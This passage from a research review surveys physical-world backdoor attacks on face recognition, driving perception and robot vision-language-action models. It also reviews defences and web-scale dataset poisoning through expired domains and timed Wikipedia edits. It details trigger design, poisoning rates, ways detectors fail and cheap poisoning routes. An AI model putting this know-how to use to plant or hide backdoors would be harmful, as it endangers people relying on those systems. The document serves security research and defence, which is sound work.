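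The attacker also does not need to photograph people wearing the trigger objects. When the researchers digitally added sunglasses or a bandana to the training photographs, real people wearing the real objects set off the backdoor about as reliably as digitally altered test pictures did. In a smaller trial with nine kinds of everyday object and a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger, clean accuracy and attack success were both above 90% once a tenth of the training data carried the sticker.

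To imitate bad conditions, Wenger and colleagues used software to blur the test photographs, compress them and add noise. The two largest objects, the sunglasses and the bandana, still worked as triggers when the damage lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary faces. For some of the smaller objects, the trigger's success rate fell along with that accuracy. Blur had done much more damage to the pixel-level checkerboard trigger used by Yang and colleagues, which consisted of the fine detail that blurring removes. A photograph poor enough to hide a trigger the size of a pair of sunglasses is often too poor for the network to recognise the wearer.

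### Why the earrings failed

Wenger and colleagues ruled out size as the reason the earrings worked poorly as a trigger, because the tattoos were about as big and worked. They then looked at which regions of a picture the networks relied on. Even a network trained with the earring trigger relied mainly on the face itself, and clip-on earrings hang at its edge.

The researchers tested the effect of position by editing the earrings into different places and training new networks for each one. The further the earring was from the centre of the face, the less often it triggered the backdoor. On VGG16, earrings worked 99% of the time on the face and 69% off it. Objects that had worked well before also became less effective when moved off the face, with sunglasses dropping from 99% to 81% and the bandana from 98% to 72%. Clean accuracy also fell by seven to ten percentage points, because the networks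 were learning from falsely labelled photographs without a strong cue that explained the labels.

A plausible reason is that the original training taught the networks to identify people by their eyes, nose and mouth, and the researchers kept all but the last two layers. If the earlier layers pass on little information about the ears, the last layers have little to learn from. The door model may also respond more to some parts of the image than others. It has to judge what a person's hands are doing near a lock, so a triangle beside the lock could work much better than the same triangle at the top of the frame.

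### Defences against worn triggers

Wenger and colleagues ran four published defences on networks backdoored with the six objects that worked as triggers. Until then, researchers had tested these defences only on patterns added by software.

Neural Cleanse, a trigger inversion method that looks for unusually small changes, found a backdoor in 60% of the networks with the dots, 30% of those with tape and 10% of those with sunglasses. It found none in the networks with a bandana or a tattoo.

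Spectral signatures found between 41% and 45% of the tampered training photographs, but deleting these and retraining lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. Activation clustering, a related method, found between 41% and 54% of the tampered photographs but also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones. Both methods rely on triggered pictures activating different neurons from ordinary ones. For real objects, the two sets of neurons overlapped heavily, probably because networks trained on many faces can already represent glasses and scarves.

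The fourth defence, STRIP, works while the model is in use. It blends each incoming picture with other pictures and flags it if the model's answer never changes, since a strong trigger should produce the same answer against any background. With its threshold set to raise a false alarm on 5% of ordinary pictures, it caught between 11% and 41% of the triggered ones. Trigger objects that people wear tend to disappear in the blend, so the answer varies as it would for an untampered picture.

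*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) responds to these failures. It notes that earlier methods could recover only small patches or faint noise spread over the whole picture, which nobody could wear. The paper describes a naive solution, which is to paste each of a collection of everyday objects onto clean faces at several places and sizes and see whether the network's answer changes. It proposes a better search and extends it to backdoors that need a combination of objects.

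### Photographs with the right names

Wenger and colleagues gave every tampered photograph in their study a false name, so a person checking the collection might have noticed ten different people in sunglasses with the same name. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, asked whether real objects still work as triggers when every label is correct and the object does not appear in the tampered photographs. They collected 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers and seven facial accessories. They also took 500 photographs of cats and 1,500 of cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book, and combined them with a public collection of mammals.

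In one example, an employee wants a face-recognition system to identify them as the chief executive whenever they wear a particular pair of sunglasses. The attacker makes faint changes to some of the executive's own photographs, without adding any pictures of the sunglasses to the training data. The changes are calculated so that training on the altered photographs changes the network's weights in nearly the same direction as training on photographs of the employee in the sunglasses, labelled as the executive. Somebody checking the data sees the executive's face under the executive's name. The attacker has to know the design of the network and have photographs of the employee in the sunglasses.

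Dao and colleagues compared several methods on five pairs of people. The strongest worked between 98% and 100% of the time when the attacker altered a tenth of the target's photographs and could change each pixel by up to about 6% of the brightness range. With half as much change allowed, it worked 98% of the time on one pair, never on another, and between 22% and 51% of the time on the other three. So a reliable trigger requires more visible alterations. Clean accuracy was always above 99%.

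The attack was weak on animals. With the larger changes, the network classified a cat beside a tennis ball as a fox, kangaroo, mongoose, sea lion or tapir between 10% and 36% of the time, depending on the target. Dao and colleagues suggest that sunglasses hide the eyes and nose, which a face network relies on, whereas a ball leaves the whole cat in view. False labels can overcome this weakness. Xiang and colleagues had used a tennis ball to make a network classify chihuahuas as Abyssinian cats 84% of the time, with 50 falsely labelled pictures in a training set of 900, though they added the ball by software.

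Before anyone had added a trigger to the training data, the network misidentified one volunteer in sunglasses as another volunteer 26% of the time. Dao and colleagues think this happened because the second volunteer's ordinary glasses resembled the sunglasses. When they added correctly labelled photographs of the second volunteer in the sunglasses, the rate rose to 81.5%. The same simple attack never worked on the other four pairs of volunteers. An attacker who can look through the data may therefore find an association that the network has already partly learned. A test set of faces without sunglasses would show neither the original weakness nor the strengthened one.

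### Road signs and driving

Later trials have used cameras that film streets, often while moving. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) trained object detectors to miss their targets when a particular everyday object was present. The attack worked about 100% of the time in most scenes, including some at long distances and extreme camera angles. The test data were 11,800 frames from up to 19 videos. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the trial is closer to 19 independent tests than to 11,800.

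*CIS-BA* (2025) reports similar figures for a trigger that depends on how objects interact in space rather than on how one pattern looks. Two detectors gave the attacker's answer nearly 100% of the time in four videos with varied light, angle and distance. The rate fell by 5% in two harder videos with steeper angles and longer distances. These six videos cover only a small sample of the conditions on a road.

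In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested road signs with a small graffiti-like mark that is visible only while the attacker shines a lamp on it. They photographed marked signs 104 times from 5 metres away and tested the photographs on two object detectors and two vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. The attacker wanted the models to miss a sign, see a sign on a blank board, or mistake one sign for another. The attack succeeded on at least 98 of the 104 photographs (94%) for every combination of model, training dataset and goal. The detectors' precision on clean signs fell by an average of 0.14 points.

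The mark triggered the backdoor less often when Yuan and colleagues made conditions worse. In three of the models, it worked in at least 96% of photographs at the standard light level, but only 84% to 90% of the time at three times that level. In fog, it worked 88% to 92% of the time across the four models. Beyond 20 metres the rate dropped sharply, because the sign became too small in the picture for the models to read. Yuan and colleagues argue that this hardly protects a car, which acts on a sign only when it is near. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car goes from 20 to 5 metres away in about a second, so the model would have few pictures to classify. The attacker in this study controls the whole training run, which someone who only contributes photographs cannot do, and Yuan and colleagues tested the models on their own, not a complete vehicle.

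In a few trials, a backdoored model has controlled a moving machine. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) describes a test in which a small open-source robot car followed lane markings in an indoor area, and the attack counted as successful if the car left its lane. The paper reports that the attack worked from different viewpoints and in different light. The car drove at 1 kilometre an hour, about a fifth of walking pace, so its camera had far more time to capture the trigger than it would at normal road speeds.

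### How a trigger gets in front of the camera

An attacker who cannot edit the picture has three ways to get the trigger into it.

| Route | Example | What the attacker has to do | Who else can set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place it | Traffic cones, a sticker, the painted triangle | Visit the place beforehand | Anyone who leaves a similar object there |
| Wear or carry it | Sunglasses, a bandana | Appear in person | Anyone with the same object |
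| Let it occur by itself | A military patch, a football | Nothing at the scene | Everyone who meets it |

An object used as a trigger must look harmless but be unlikely to appear unless the attacker places it. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses two traffic cones, which are common on roads, in a particular shape and position. The researchers searched common traffic datasets and found no such arrangement, so a random test set drawn from those datasets would contain many cones but no trigger.

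*The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), a statement from IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, gives a military example of a trigger that occurs naturally. A model sorts people into possible soldiers and civilians by whether they wear fatigues, and an attacker has trained it to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The attacker's soldiers need no special equipment because they would wear the patch anyway. The patch still has to be rare in the developer's test photographs, so the safest choice for the attacker would be the patch of a unit that the developer never photographed, which its soldiers might wear every day.

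*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) describes a backdoor that makes a car's model give an instruction to accelerate when it sees a football in the street, possibly towards children at play. The attacker need never go near the car, but cannot choose the victim or the day, because any football can trigger the backdoor. The researchers say that standard performance validation would not reveal it. That is right if the validation pictures show no footballs in the road, but developers who think about children chasing balls have a reason to include some, while they have no comparable reason to include two cones in one particular arrangement.

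### The painted triangle

A burglar targeting a single house has some advantages over someone attacking a car. The camera does not move, the distance to the door is fixed, and the burglar can study the view beforehand. A mark as large as a dinner plate would cover enough pixels, but the householder is more likely to scrub off a mark that size.

The mark still has to work under several conditions at once. The burglar paints quickly, so the sides come out crooked. The paint may be nearly the colour of the door, and at night many cameras switch to infrared, in which two colours that differ by day can look the same. Rain on the lens blurs the picture, and the camera compresses it before sending it. During the break-in, the only time the mark matters, the burglar's own back may hide part of the triangle. The company's cameras hang at different heights, so a triangle that worked on a neighbour's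 door may appear at a different angle on this one. The trials suggest that a large, plain trigger that varied in the training photographs could work under most of these conditions separately, but no trial tested all the conditions together or used a door.

Because the model has to accept crookedly painted triangles, a child's chalk triangle on the door or a triangular warning sign about the dog may also activate the backdoor. Dao and colleagues call such accidental activations a key limitation of their attack. They took 8,104 photographs to study them and found that unintended objects and people could cause a network to output the target's name. This is also why they limit the sunglasses trigger to one employee. If it worked for everyone, the network would identify colleagues in similar sunglasses as the chief executive, and they would report the fault.

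Householders would be slower to notice the fault. On a quiet door with a chalk triangle, the backdoored model answers "normal", which is correct. The fault appears only when somebody unconnected with the attacker breaks in through a door that happens to have a triangle on it. The company would then see a missed burglary, but its model already misses some.

By contrast, an alarm firm's triangular sticker might be on thousands of doors, including some that burglars would break into. If the model mistook the stickers for the trigger, those break-ins could show up as errors in the company's own clean test.

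## Trials on robots

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements, so a backdoor in one can do harm directly. Most trials use an arm with a gripper, so a backdoor can make the robot drop, grab or carry something.

### From instruction to movement

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, write the control loop as

a_t = π(I_t, T, s_t) and s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t).

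At step t, the model π receives the camera images I_t, the instruction T and the arm's joint positions s_t, and returns an action a_t. The action is often seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one that opens or closes it. F stands for the physical world's response to the action. The arm moves, the cameras take new images, and the model computes the next action.

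The training data are demonstrations in which a person steers the arm through a task while the system records images, joint positions and movements. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded movements more probable given the images and instruction, so the movements serve as labels. In a poisoned demonstration, the arm does something other than the instructed task.

Developers mostly test a model by letting the robot attempt tasks and counting the successes. They can also compare the model's predicted movements with those in held-out demonstrations, but this is a poor guide to performance, because an arm can reach a brick by many different paths. Many run their trials in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. Three of the suites vary the positions of objects, the objects themselves, and the goals, respectively, and the fourth consists of longer tasks. Each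 task comes with 50 demonstrations. On a real arm, developers often run only a few dozen attempts.

### Thirty attempts

Suppose a robot succeeds in 15 of 30 attempts. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 18 points either way, which puts the true success rate between roughly 32% and 68%.

Comparing two models is even less precise. With 30 attempts each, the margin of error on the difference is about 25 percentage points. If poisoning had lowered the true success rate from 50% to 30%, the developer would miss the change about two times in three. To bring the margin for one model down to 5 points, the developer would need about 384 attempts. At 30 seconds each, that is more than three hours of robot time, not counting the time to put the objects back.

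Simulated attempts are easier to run, and 500 of them at a success rate of 95% give a margin of error of about 2 points, but they repeat the same ten tasks. Because the benchmark is public, an attacker can look through every scene and choose a trigger object that appears in none of them.

### A box that changes the robot's goal

Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, tested an attack they call GoBA in simulation. The attacker can add demonstrations to the training data but knows nothing about the model. In the main experiment, the trigger was a box with a toxic-material label, and the attacker wanted the robot arm to pick up the box and put it on the right side of the work surface, whatever the instruction. One demonstration in ten was poisoned.

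The trials used two openly available models. OpenVLA generates its actions piece by piece, as a language model generates words, while π0 starts from random noise and refines it into a movement. Each figure below for a backdoored model is the average of three evaluation runs.

| LIBERO suite | π0: clean success, untampered → backdoored | π0: attacker's goal reached | OpenVLA: clean success, untampered → backdoored | OpenVLA: attacker's goal reached |
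|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 96.8% → 97.5% | 95.1% | 84.7% → 86.0% | 57.9% |
| Objects | 98.8% → 99.1% | 98.1% | 88.4% → 92.9% | 63.1% |
| Goals | 95.8% → 95.5% | 97.0% | 79.2% → 80.5% | 53.0% |
| Long tasks | 85.2% → 87.3% | 97.9% | 53.7% → 58.9% | 59.6% |

The backdoored model did better than the untampered one in seven of the eight comparisons, so a developer choosing by score would usually have picked it. With the box in the scene, the backdoored versions of OpenVLA and π0 both failed at their assigned task in at least 97% of trials. OpenVLA reached the attacker's goal much less often than π0, but it usually attempted it. In at least a third of its trials, it touched or lifted the box but failed to put it in the right place.

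Zhou and colleagues then varied the trigger, a packet of cookies, on OpenVLA. Plain white packaging raised the attack's success rate from 62% to 77%. Using a knife, which is hard to grasp, lowered it to 26%, though the arm tried and failed to complete the attacker's task another 59% of the time. Shrinking the packet to a tenth of its width and a thousandth of its volume made almost no difference, provided the training demonstrations also showed the tiny packet.

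A model trained on one size of cookie packet generally ignored the other sizes, though the model trained on an enlarged packet also responded to the normal one. A tester who happened to put cookies on the table could miss the backdoor because the packet was the wrong size.

### Failure without a goal

BadVLA, which another team published in 2025, uses a patch on the camera image as its trigger. The attacker controls the training and teaches the part of the model that processes images to represent patched and clean pictures as differently as possible. The patch then makes the arm go wrong without pursuing any particular goal. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, also simulated, BadVLA made the robot fail in 95% to 100% of attempts, depending on the suite, whether the trigger was the patch or a mug. GoBA's range was 97.5% to 99.5%, so an attacker who only wants failure gains little from its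 more specific goal, but GoBA doesn't require control of the training.

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-ran both attacks with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned instead of 10%. They tested four models on the four LIBERO suites, with 500 clean and 500 triggered attempts for each combination. GoBA now reached its goal in only 8% to 17% of attempts, depending on the model. The arm nearly always approached the trigger object but often failed to carry it to the end. Even so, the arm failed at its original task in 73% to 94% of attempts with GoBA and 67% to 91% with BadVLA. Untampered models failed in 6% to 32% of attempts with the same object in view.

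Huang and colleagues were promoting their own attack, which reached its goal 78% of the time on average, and they changed GoBA's trigger object and target for the comparison. The gap between 97% and 13% for π0 therefore has more than one possible cause.

GoBA also lowered clean success. On the long tasks, one model dropped to 58.2%, compared with a published score of 94.5% for the untampered version. Some of that gap may come from differences in how the two teams ran the test, but a developer would notice a fall of 36 points. LIBERO is a public benchmark, so a developer using it can look up roughly what an untampered model should score, whereas the customer in *BadNets* had no untampered network to compare with.

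### Dropping an object on cue

In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) chose a smaller target, a single action that occurs in many tasks. Their backdoor makes the gripper open while it is holding something. In the main trials, the trigger appeared in the simulator as soon as the object rose to a set height, and an attack counted as successful if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds.

The researchers compared two triggers, a red dot drawn in the top left corner of the camera image and the word "carefully" added to the instruction. For each setting they trained three models and tested each model in 200 simulated attempts. The training set held 432 demonstrations.

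| Share of demonstrations poisoned | Red dot | Word | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 22) | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25% (about 5) | 99.8% | 66.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.31% (one or two) | 98.7% | 31.2% | 98.2% |

Results for the trigger word varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. At 1.25%, the standard deviation across the three models was 57 points, about what we would expect if the backdoor worked almost perfectly in two of them and not at all in the third. At 0.31%, the figures are consistent with one success and two failures. An attacker who used a word as the trigger could not be sure that the backdoor would work in a given training run.

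Clean success stayed at 95% or more of an untampered model's rate in all these settings. The word "carefully" is also a worrying trigger because the benchmark's fixed instructions don't include it, but somebody asking a robot to move a wine glass might well say it.

A model poisoned with both the dot and the word relied almost entirely on the dot. The attack succeeded 100% of the time without the word, but only 1% of the time without the dot. The dot also carried over to a different LIBERO suite, where it worked in 96% of the 134 attempts that got as far as lifting the object, while the word worked once in 138. Changing the dot's size, shape or transparency hardly mattered, but moving it to the centre of the image cut its success rate from 99.5% to 0.5%, a weakness it shared with the butterfly in the corner of the deer pictures.

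### Real arms

Trials on real arms are much smaller than those in simulation. Xu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues each ran one after their simulations. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) used only a real arm, the low-cost SO-101, and tested smolVLA, a small open model for such hardware. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm. Its models took camera images but no instruction, so they were not full vision-language-action models.

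| Trial | Trigger | Poisoned demonstrations | Task done without the trigger | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Blue cube at a set place | 4% | Not reported | Attack worked in 40 of 200 attempts |
| Huang and colleagues | Blue cup | 2 beside 200 clean ones for each of four tasks | 48 of 80 (untampered: 50 of 80) | Attacker's task done in 46 of 80, original task failed in 72 of 80 |
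| Bühler and Schutera | The word "!Imperio" | 3 beside 320 clean ones | About 15 of 30 | Original task done in 0 of 90 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary workshop objects | 5, or 10% | 37 of 40 | Attack worked in 36 of 40 |

The 20% rate Xu and colleagues measured is far below their rates in simulation. Their cube stayed still, but its position in the image changed as the arm and camera moved, and this kind of change had made the red dot fail in simulation. Zhang and colleagues placed their triggers at the edge of the workspace, in view of an overhead camera, which may partly explain their much higher rate.

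The 36 of 40 reported by Zhang and colleagues combines ten attempts at each of two tasks on each of two arms. Without the trigger, the backdoored FANUC arm sorted screws correctly in 8 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate between about 44% and 97%. A tenth of the demonstrations were poisoned, though they describe that share as a minute fraction.

When the trigger was present, the backdoored arms dropped a screw or a roll of solder wire while lifting it. Industrial arms have controllers that stop movements beyond set limits on position, speed or force. Zhang and colleagues point out that these controllers can fail to prevent such a drop, because every movement stays within the limits.

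### Three recordings beside 320

Bühler and Schutera's robot had to pick up a blue Lego brick and put it on a black square within 30 seconds. They trained three models on the same 320 clean demonstrations, adding one poisoned demonstration for the second model and three for the third. In each poisoned demonstration, the instruction began with "!Imperio", and the arm went to a fixed position and stayed there.

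Each model made 120 attempts, ten for each combination of three instructions and four placements of the trigger word (none, front, middle and end). The word was therefore absent from 30 attempts and present in 90. The model with three poisoned demonstrations never completed the task when the word was present, and the arm locked into the attacker's position. With no successes in 90 attempts, its true success rate under the trigger was probably below about 3%. The word also worked in the middle and at the end of the instruction, although it appeared only at the front in the training data.

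Without the trigger word, all three models succeeded about half the time. Bühler and Schutera conclude that poisoning leaves normal behaviour unaffected, but 30 attempts per model show only that any change in success rate was probably smaller than about 25 percentage points.

The trigger "!Imperio" also lowered the untampered model's success rate, from about 50% to 27.8% (25 of 90 attempts), probably because the model had never seen an instruction like that. So part of the robot's failure under the trigger would have happened without a backdoor. With one poisoned demonstration, the success rate under the trigger was 6.7% (6 of 90), which should be compared with 27.8% rather than 50%.

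Comparing movements with held-out demonstrations did not reveal that model's backdoor, even when the trigger word was present. Bühler and Schutera scored from 0 to 1 how closely each model's predicted movements matched those in 80 held-out demonstrations. The model with one poisoned demonstration scored 0.94 both with and without the trigger word, although with the word it almost never placed the brick. Its movements were close to the recorded ones but not precise enough to finish the job. The score with the trigger dropped sharply, to 0.17, only with three poisoned demonstrations.

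These results look better for the attacker than Xu and colleagues' unreliable word trigger. The two attacks differ in difficulty, since making an arm drop an object on cue requires timing that freezing it does not. But Bühler and Schutera trained only one model at each poisoning level, and Xu and colleagues' three runs show how much results can vary by chance when the attacker has a handful of demonstrations and a text trigger. A second model trained on the same three recordings might have behaved differently.

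### A starting position as the trigger

Guo and colleagues built a backdoor triggered by a particular set of joint angles in a robot arm at the start of a task, so the attacker adds nothing to the scene or the instruction. They argue that an arm's starting position varies little from one place to another, which makes it a more reliable trigger than an object in front of a camera. They use a search program to find a starting position that triggers the backdoor but differs only slightly from the normal one.

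In one study, the imagined attacker is a maintenance technician who resets the joints as part of routine calibration. The study tested five models on five tasks with an SO-101 arm and reports an attack success rate of over 90% without any loss of normal performance. An attack counts as successful if the robot fails at its task. If an untampered model already fails half the time, as smolVLA did in Bühler and Schutera's trial with the same kind of arm, a 90% failure rate is 40 percentage points above its normal rate.

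A test that starts every attempt from the standard position can't find this backdoor, whatever objects the tester puts on the table. Testers could vary the starting position, but the arm has six joints, and trying five settings for each would take 15,625 attempts, or about 130 hours at 30 seconds each. They would find the backdoor sooner if positions near the trigger also set it off, provided they noticed the extra failures among the ordinary ones.

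Guo and colleagues also propose a benign use for such backdoors. Someone who publishes a collection of demonstrations could plant one in it, then put a suspect robot in the secret position to see whether its makers had trained it on that collection.

### Trust in shared recordings

Recording demonstrations is slow, so hobbyists and laboratories share them. Bühler and Schutera, who used the open-source robotics library LeRobot, report that its community collection holds 481 datasets with about 22,900 demonstrations. They warn that nothing guarantees the contributors are honest. If the 1% poisoned share in their experiment also sufficed at that scale, an attacker would need to contribute about 230 poisoned demonstrations, and could make them without a robot by altering existing recordings.

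The figure of 230 poisoned examples is a projection, because Bühler and Schutera did not poison a large collection. They leave open whether the same share would be necessary or sufficient in one. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, far fewer than 230 might be enough. The wider evidence on poisoning data gathered from the web also shows that more is possible than anyone has done.

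Checking robot demonstrations by hand is more practical than checking the training text of a large language model. If every demonstration in the collection lasted 15 seconds, as Bühler and Schutera's did, one person could watch them all in about 95 hours. Bühler and Schutera's poisoned recordings would be easy to spot, since each repeats a single camera frame throughout and the arm's target never changes. GoBA's would take more attention because they show a person competently moving a box. A checker would have to compare each video with its instruction to notice that moving the box was not part of the task.

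### Watching the robot while it works

Some researchers try to detect the backdoor when it fires. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector that runs alongside the model. One part learns what the model's internal representation of its inputs looks like during ordinary attempts, and the other learns how that representation normally changes from one layer to the next. The detector raises an alarm if the representation or the way it changes departs too far from the usual pattern. The defender needs access to the model's internals and a set of attempts known to be free of the trigger, but doesn't need to know what the trigger is.

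The researchers fitted the detector on three of the ten long LIBERO tasks and tested it on others. For comparison, they also fitted it on every task.

| Simulated attack | Caught on new tasks | False alarms on new tasks | Caught on familiar tasks | False alarms on familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 1.6% |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.6% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 100% | 1.3% |

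The percentages for new tasks are consistent with 350 attempts of each kind for BadVLA and GoBA and 250 for DropVLA. Ten other detectors did no better than *TMT* on any of the three attacks, and most did far worse. STRIP, the picture-blending method that did poorly on sunglasses and bandanas, caught 4% of the GoBA attempts. It looks for an output that stays the same, but a robot carrying a box does something different at every step.

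At the 8.6% false alarm rate, a robot that did 500 jobs a day would stop needlessly about 43 times a day, perhaps for years before anyone used the trigger.

The results on new tasks also depend on the backdoor first firing on a familiar task, which the defender can't arrange. The second part of the detector chooses which pair of layers to watch only after the first part has flagged a suspicious attempt on such a task and the scores have confirmed it. On new tasks, the first part alone caught 0.6% of the GoBA attempts and 15.2% of the DropVLA attempts. The researchers also describe their comparison with the other detectors as post hoc, so a test by another team would carry more weight.

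The detector also has to raise the alarm in time. When it caught DropVLA on new tasks, the alarm came on average 5.7 decisions after the trigger appeared, and each decision covers a short sequence of movements. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the gripper opened within about a hundredth of a second, so an alarm that late would come after the robot had dropped the object. For GoBA, the average delay was 0.3 decisions, soon enough to stop the arm before it carried the box anywhere.

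The researchers fitted the detector on two tasks with a real robot arm and tested it on two others, with 30 attempts per task. It caught every GoBA attempt and raised no false alarms. An older anomaly detector did equally well, although in simulation on new tasks it had caught only 0.6% of GoBA attempts and raised false alarms on 37% of ordinary ones. The real tasks were probably too easy to show which method was better.

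A defender who has discovered the trigger can also repair the model. In the same study, the researchers trained a copy of each backdoored model to act with the trigger present as the original did without it. In simulation, the success rate on the original task with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96%, and performance without the trigger changed by about 2 points at most. This training needs scenes that contain the trigger, so it can't help a developer who has never seen the backdoor activate.

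Further training on clean demonstrations alone, which requires no such knowledge, was much less effective. In simulation, it reduced the success rate of Huang and colleagues' attack from 86% to 73% and lowered normal performance by 5 points. Zhang and colleagues retrained the backdoored model for their screw-sorting task on clean data, but the arm still responded to the trigger in 3 or 4 of 5 attempts and sorted correctly in none.

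Zhang and colleagues' own defence filters each image before the model sees it. It separates the objects that matter for the task from the rest of the workspace and covers places outside the task area where the model's attention is unusually high. With this filter, the arm completed the sorting task in all five triggered attempts. Zhang and colleagues also count one successful attack among five attempts with the filter, and they don't reconcile the two figures. The filter had little effect on the arm's speed. In ten minutes with a powerful graphics card, the arm completed 31 cycles without the filter and 32 with it. With a small computer of the kind a factory might mount beside the robot, it completed 32 cycles without the filter and 29 with it.

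The filter depends on the trigger being in the background. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could put the trigger on the arm or on an object the robot handles, and that the filter does not defend against triggers in the instruction. The filter would also have nothing to cover up if the trigger were the arm's starting position.

Xu and colleagues suggest guarding the dangerous action instead. A separate check could refuse or delay the command to open the gripper when the arm's position or the force on its fingers shows that it is still holding something in mid-air. They have not tested this check, but it would work without depending on what the trigger was. It would not stop GoBA, in which the arm picks up a box, carries it across the table and puts it down gently, because the arm does not release the box in mid-air.

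## Evidence from systems and data sources in use

There is strong real-world evidence that outsiders can alter the data developers train on. Some reports describe people trying to do this, but most don't involve a trigger. As of October 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of anyone using a planted trigger against a deployed system.

### Buying part of a data set

Datasets of billions of images are too expensive to distribute as files, and copyright and privacy rules also restrict sharing them. The maintainer therefore publishes a list of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the list stays fixed while the images can change. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address. The buyer can't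 edit the captions but can choose addresses whose captions suit the attack.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten collections and calculated what share of each collection $1,000 would buy. They later added three newer collections. The last column of the table gives each share multiplied by the size of the collection.

| Collection | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Pictures that is |
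|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | 0.09% | 0.01% | 35,000 |

Their text gives slightly higher shares than their table, from 0.02% to 0.79% across the original ten datasets. Either way, the sums are small. They estimate that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 pictures, would cost $60 a year. Older collections have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly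 and colleagues found for language models, an attacker gets more for the same money from the large collections.

An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download from it. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each collection, logged every request, and answered each with an error message. They counted a download only when a single IP address had requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in a collection and at least half of that address's requests were for that collection. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

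To test what an attacker could do with purchased domains, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as obscene, worked more than 90% of the time. Each attack targeted one particular picture, and they did not try to plant a trigger that works on any picture. The experiments therefore show that purchased domains can change what a model does, but not that they are enough for a backdoor.

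### Editing just before the snapshot

Volunteers undo about half of the vandalism on Wikipedia within five minutes, but developers train on snapshots, which Wikipedia makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. Programs copy the articles in order of ID number at a steady pace, so someone who has studied the previous snapshot can usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article will be copied. An edit made shortly before then goes into the snapshot and stays there even if a volunteer removes it from the live page an hour later.

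Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of Wikipedia's public edit records, without making any edits themselves, to estimate that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. The figure for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They don't expect anyone to reach these levels, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. But an attacker who needed only a few hundred poisoned documents, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, could stay far below that.

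### What the keepers have changed

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and practically any change to the file changes the code. If the keeper publishes a hash for each picture, developers can discard pictures that no longer match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the keepers of all ten collections, six began publishing hashes, including CC-3M and the LAION collections. The researchers also added a hash check to the download tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they logged, but made it optional.

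The three datasets released after their warning have no hashes. PubFig and another old face dataset do, but most scripts people use to download them ignore the hashes.

Checking hashes also rejects usable pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Resizing or re-saving a picture is enough to break the match. A developer who insisted on matching hashes would therefore lose 62% of the surviving pictures, even if no attacker had tampered with any of them. Hashes also can't reveal tampering that happened before the dataset's maintainer listed the picture.

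For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors clean it. They estimate that waiting one day would catch 90% of malicious edits. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the procedure. Text gathered from the whole web can't be verified with a hash, because there is no original to compare it with.

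Attackers can plant backdoors by altering a model directly, as well as through its training data. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe how the security firm Wiz gained unauthorised access to public and private models on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. Wiz was looking for weaknesses to report, but a hostile intruder could have begun altering models.

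### Has anyone done it?

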